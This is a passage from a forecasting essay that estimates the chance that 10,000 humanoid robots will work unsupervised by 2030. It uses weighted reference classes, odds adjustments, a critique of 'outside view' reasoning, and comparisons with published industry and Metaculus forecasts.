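For driverless transport, the survival table gives 17%. The figure should be higher because robots from any maker count towards the target. When any company's success counts, at least 8 of the carmakers' 32 promises (25%) came true no more than three years late. But most of those promises were for a first product or service, and the target here is 10,000 machines at work, which should lower the figure. The forecast of 20% is a judgement that weighs these two differences.

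**Factory machines.** Interact Analysis estimates that about 2,000 of the humanoids built in 2025, only about 10%, went into real-world use. If all of them worked unwatched, the number would have to grow by 38% a year to reach 10,000 by the end of 2030. American factories increased their stock of robots by about 45% a year from 1982 to 1985, but by only 21% a year up to 1991. The number of computers grew by 29% a year in the 1960s, and numerically controlled machine tools by 16%. Reaching the target would therefore take growth that the earlier machines sustained only briefly. The growth would actually have to be faster than 38%, because most of the 2,000 were in small trials. From a base of 200 today, it would have to be 166% a year for four years. On the other hand, robots from any maker in any country count, and 10,000 is a modest total for the world. The forecast gives a 30% chance of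 reaching it, which is again a judgement.

**Recent AI software.** By Todd's rule of thumb, what AI company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Tesla took three times as long as Musk forecast, the worst case under that rule, it would make its first outside deliveries in March 2030. Other makers might well be ahead of Tesla by then, so the target would probably be met if robots follow this pattern, with an estimated probability of 80%.

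In the fairest large samples of **technology forecasts in general**, between 38% and 45% came true on time or nearly so. This class is a poor match for robots, but nobody selected its cases for being late or early, and it is a good corrective to the other three classes. The forecast uses 40%.

The weight on each class of technology is a judgement about how similar it is to robots. Driverless cars get the most weight because they, like robots, must handle rare situations in the physical world.

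| Class | Chance of reaching the target | Central weight | Sceptic's weight | Optimist's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless transport | 20% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Factory machines | 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recent AI software | 80% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Technology forecasts in general | 40% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Weighted average** | | **37%** | **28%** | **54%** |

With the central weights, the sum is 0.35 × 20% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 36.5%. A forecaster who chose a single reference class to suit their view could have reached 20% or 80% from the same evidence. The sceptic and the optimist differ by only 26 percentage points when they both use all four classes.

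### Adjusting for what the classes leave out

The next step is to adjust for how humanoids differ from the classes, where it is very easy to count a fact twice. For example, the factory class already includes one good reason for optimism, that errors behind a factory fence do little harm, because this was also true of welding robots. Similarly, the driverless class already reflects the long tail of rare situations, and the software class reflects the pace of AI research. To give any of these facts more influence without counting it twice, a forecaster can change the weights of the classes instead of adjusting the result.

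Two differences seem mostly new. First, buyers are readier, because carmakers have decades of experience with robots and Chinese governments are paying for factories and supporting early customers. Interact Analysis calls government support the primary reason for the expansion in China. None of the four classes had both advantages, so the forecast multiplies the odds by 1.5. Second, robot hands still wear out, and no supplier makes them in bulk. Driverless cars needed new sensors on an ordinary car, and software needed no new body. The factory class does include new hardware, so the average already reflects part of this difficulty. Multiplying the odds by 0.75 seems about right for the rest.

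Both factors are judgements. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the central 36.5% corresponds to odds of 0.365 ÷ 0.635, or 0.575. Multiplying by both factors gives odds of 0.575 × 1.5 × 0.75 = 0.647, or a probability of 39%.

### Updating on $3 billion

The last step is to update the forecast when people commit large sums of money. The largest commitment so far is the roughly $3 billion that investors put into humanoid robot companies in 2025. State of AI reports that Figure alone closed a round of more than $1 billion that September, at a valuation of $39 billion.

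If the target were within reach, the probability of such a surge in investment might be 90%. But investors might well have spent the money anyway, as they did on Cruise and Argo AI, because excitement about AI attracts funding to robot companies whether or not their robots work. If the probability of a surge is 75% in a world that misses the target, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. The odds then rise from 0.647 to 0.776, and the probability of reaching the target rises from 39% to 44%.

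It would be a mistake to update again on the growth in robot production, because the money paid for much of it.

Applying the same three factors to the other two columns gives 34% for the sceptic and 61% for the optimist. So the forecast is a little under 50%, though a reasonable person could put it noticeably higher or lower.

| Step | Sceptic | Central | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the classes | 28% | 37% | 54% |
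| After adjusting for buyers and hands | 30% | 39% | 56% |
| After the investment | 34% | 44% | 61% |

The gap would be wider if the two sides also disagreed about the chances within each class, as real sceptics and optimists do. If the sceptic thinks a first service is almost no guide to the deployment of 10,000 machines, cuts the driverless figure from 20% to 5%, and rejects all three later adjustments, the answer falls to about 19%. If the optimist doubles the factory figure to 60% and changes nothing else, it rises to about 68%. Most of the spread between 19% and 68% comes from differences of opinion that more calculation won't resolve.

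### "Taboo Outside View"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, criticized calculations of this kind in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but after two years of hearing them do so, he thought the phrase did more harm than good because it had come to cover at least eight different things. People used it for real reference classes with a dataset, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. The good reputation of reference class forecasting then made all the other uses seem more credible.

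He would reserve the term "reference class" for a large sample with a tight analogy, and call anything weaker an analogy. Only the class of general technology forecasts has a large enough sample, and its analogy is loose. The driverless class has seven cases, and the factory class consists of one industry and two comparisons. The forecast is therefore better described as resting on three analogies and one base rate.

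He also objects to trying several methods and then averaging them with weights chosen by intuition. He thinks the forecasting tournaments didn't teach this, and that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied them, doesn't recommend it. His objection applies to the table of weights, where 0.35 is a guess. But each weight is the probability that robots will follow a certain pattern, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate, which wouldn't be possible with only an intuition about the final answer.

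Commenters on the essay mostly wanted a milder rule. One reviewer, who voted against the essay, thought the distinction between the two views was too useful to ban and proposed that people say which method they mean. Kokotajlo called that version very sensible but stood by the original. Another commenter thought the items on each list did have something in common, since one list covers reasoning from patterns and the other covers reasoning from mechanisms.

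A useful check is to set the classes aside and ask what would have to happen. First, somebody has to build the robots. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. If it continued to 2031, makers would produce about 75 million humanoids a year, far more than the target requires. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement, and existing suppliers already make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Agility now makes perhaps 150 to 500 robots a year at its plant and aims for 10,000. The chance that makers build enough robots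 by 2030 must be about 97%.

The robots also have to do several jobs reliably enough for one person to look after ten of them. Figure's robots failed at 44% of their chores in unfamiliar homes, but warehouses are easier and there are four years left, so a rough estimate of the chance is 60%. Finally, outside customers have to find the robots worth paying for in large numbers, when a cheaper fixed machine can often do the same job. If the robots are reliable, the chance of that might be 65%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.97 × 0.60 × 0.65, or about 38%.

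This is close to 44%, but the agreement is only slightly reassuring, because someone who already knows the first answer can easily choose three numbers that match it. The check is more useful for showing that almost none of the doubt is about building the machines.

### How published forecasts compare

No published forecast addresses quite the same question. Investment banks forecast sales, as in the Bank of America research described in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Market research firms such as Interact Analysis forecast shipments and turning points. Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts for accuracy, has the most specific questions, including *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots* and several listed in *Questions by exmateriae*.

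| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | How it differs from the target | Interest or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 | Shipments for any use, watched or not | Sells services to investors and companies |
| Interact Analysis | June 2026 | Commercial turning point after 2032; more than 700,000 shipped for real-world use in 2035 | Includes robots that people supervise | Sells market reports |
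| Metaculus | October 2025 | 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | Sales to homes, with or without remote operators | 23 forecasters |
| Metaculus | June 2025 | 10% chance that Tesla makes 1,000 identical, autonomous humanoids before 2028 | One company's production | 151 forecasters, but 18 months old |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own by August 2032 | An ability, with no customers required | 16 forecasters |

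If shipments grow steadily between Bank of America's two figures, makers will ship about 2.4 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030. The target needs fewer than one in 200 of them, so even a tenth of that total would be more than enough. But the forecast counts all shipments, and in 2025 about nine in ten humanoids shipped went to laboratories, data collection and entertainment, so the target is harder to meet than the totals suggest.

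Interact Analysis's forecast is the most useful comparison because it counts robots in real-world use separately. Growth at a constant annual rate from about 2,000 such robots in 2025 to 700,000 in 2035 would mean roughly 37,000 in 2030. The firm expects the growth to come late, so its figure for 2030 must be lower. It also expects most near-term deployments to be semi-autonomous, with people controlling some tasks remotely. Perhaps 20,000 or 30,000 robots would be at work by 2030, and the chance that 10,000 of them would work without a person watching them seems about even, which fits a forecast slightly below 50%.

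The crowd's number for home robots is hard to believe because it is higher than the total for all humanoids that Bank of America's figures imply. Lichtenberg doesn't expect household humanoids until the 2040s. The crowd's initial forecast was even higher. In November 2024, 17 forecasters gave a median of 4.7 million, with half of the probability between 1.6 and 11.3 million, according to Metaculus.

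Forecasts of production have been too low as well as too high. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) forecast shipments of just over 40,000 humanoids in 2032, but makers had probably built between a third and a half of that number by the end of 2025. The crowd's 10% for Tesla also looks much too low. Tesla was reportedly making several hundred robots a week by August 2026, which would add up to 1,000 within a month or so, although the question also requires identical robots that act without human control. Volunteers at Metaculus have also become more optimistic about price. In October 2025 they gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video would sell for less than $20,000 before 2030, and by July 2026 they gave 74%. A cheap robot isn't necessarily useful, though, and in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Ľuboš Saloky, one of the site's professional forecasters,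 still describes humanoids as "experimental rather than production-ready".

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. This is probably the most careful source on AI in general, but it is less useful for robots. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and if so expects this around 2050. But the definition covers only non-physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to pick up an object. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses a more relevant question, which is what share of American ride-hailing trips will be in autonomous vehicles.

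The panel may also be too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. The experts have since raised their expectations of AI's impact slightly, and the superforecasters have raised theirs by about twice as much. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to manage software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model managed tasks of just over three hours before the survey closed.

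Readers have to check the wording of the panel's questions as carefully as the definition of a robot. The institute initially reported a 23% probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that the world best matched that scenario, which is a different quantity. The institute corrected the report.

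Some of the largest numbers can't be compared with the target. *Are humanoid robots creepy?* (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025) cites Goldman Sachs's forecast of $38 billion in humanoid sales by 2035 and Morgan Stanley's of a $5 trillion market by mid-century. Interact Analysis's figures imply a price of about $21,000 a robot. At that price, Goldman's total would be about 1.8 million robots, but we still wouldn't know how many of them work alone. Cone and McLoughlin also note that Musk's pay deal reportedly doesn't pay out in full until Tesla sells a million humanoids, which is a strong incentive both to build them and to talk about them.

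People in the industry disagree with one another about as much as outsiders do. Caixin Global's *Bringing humanoid robots to market could be anywhere from two years* (2026) collected estimates of when humanoids will reach market scale, ranging from 2027 to a decade away. The 2027 estimate came from Wang Xiaogang, who chairs a robot company.

At the other extreme, Brooks predicts in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Even if he is right, robots could still reach the target, because it would be enough to have ten thousand wheeled robots with simple grippers moving boxes and loading machines where few people walk.
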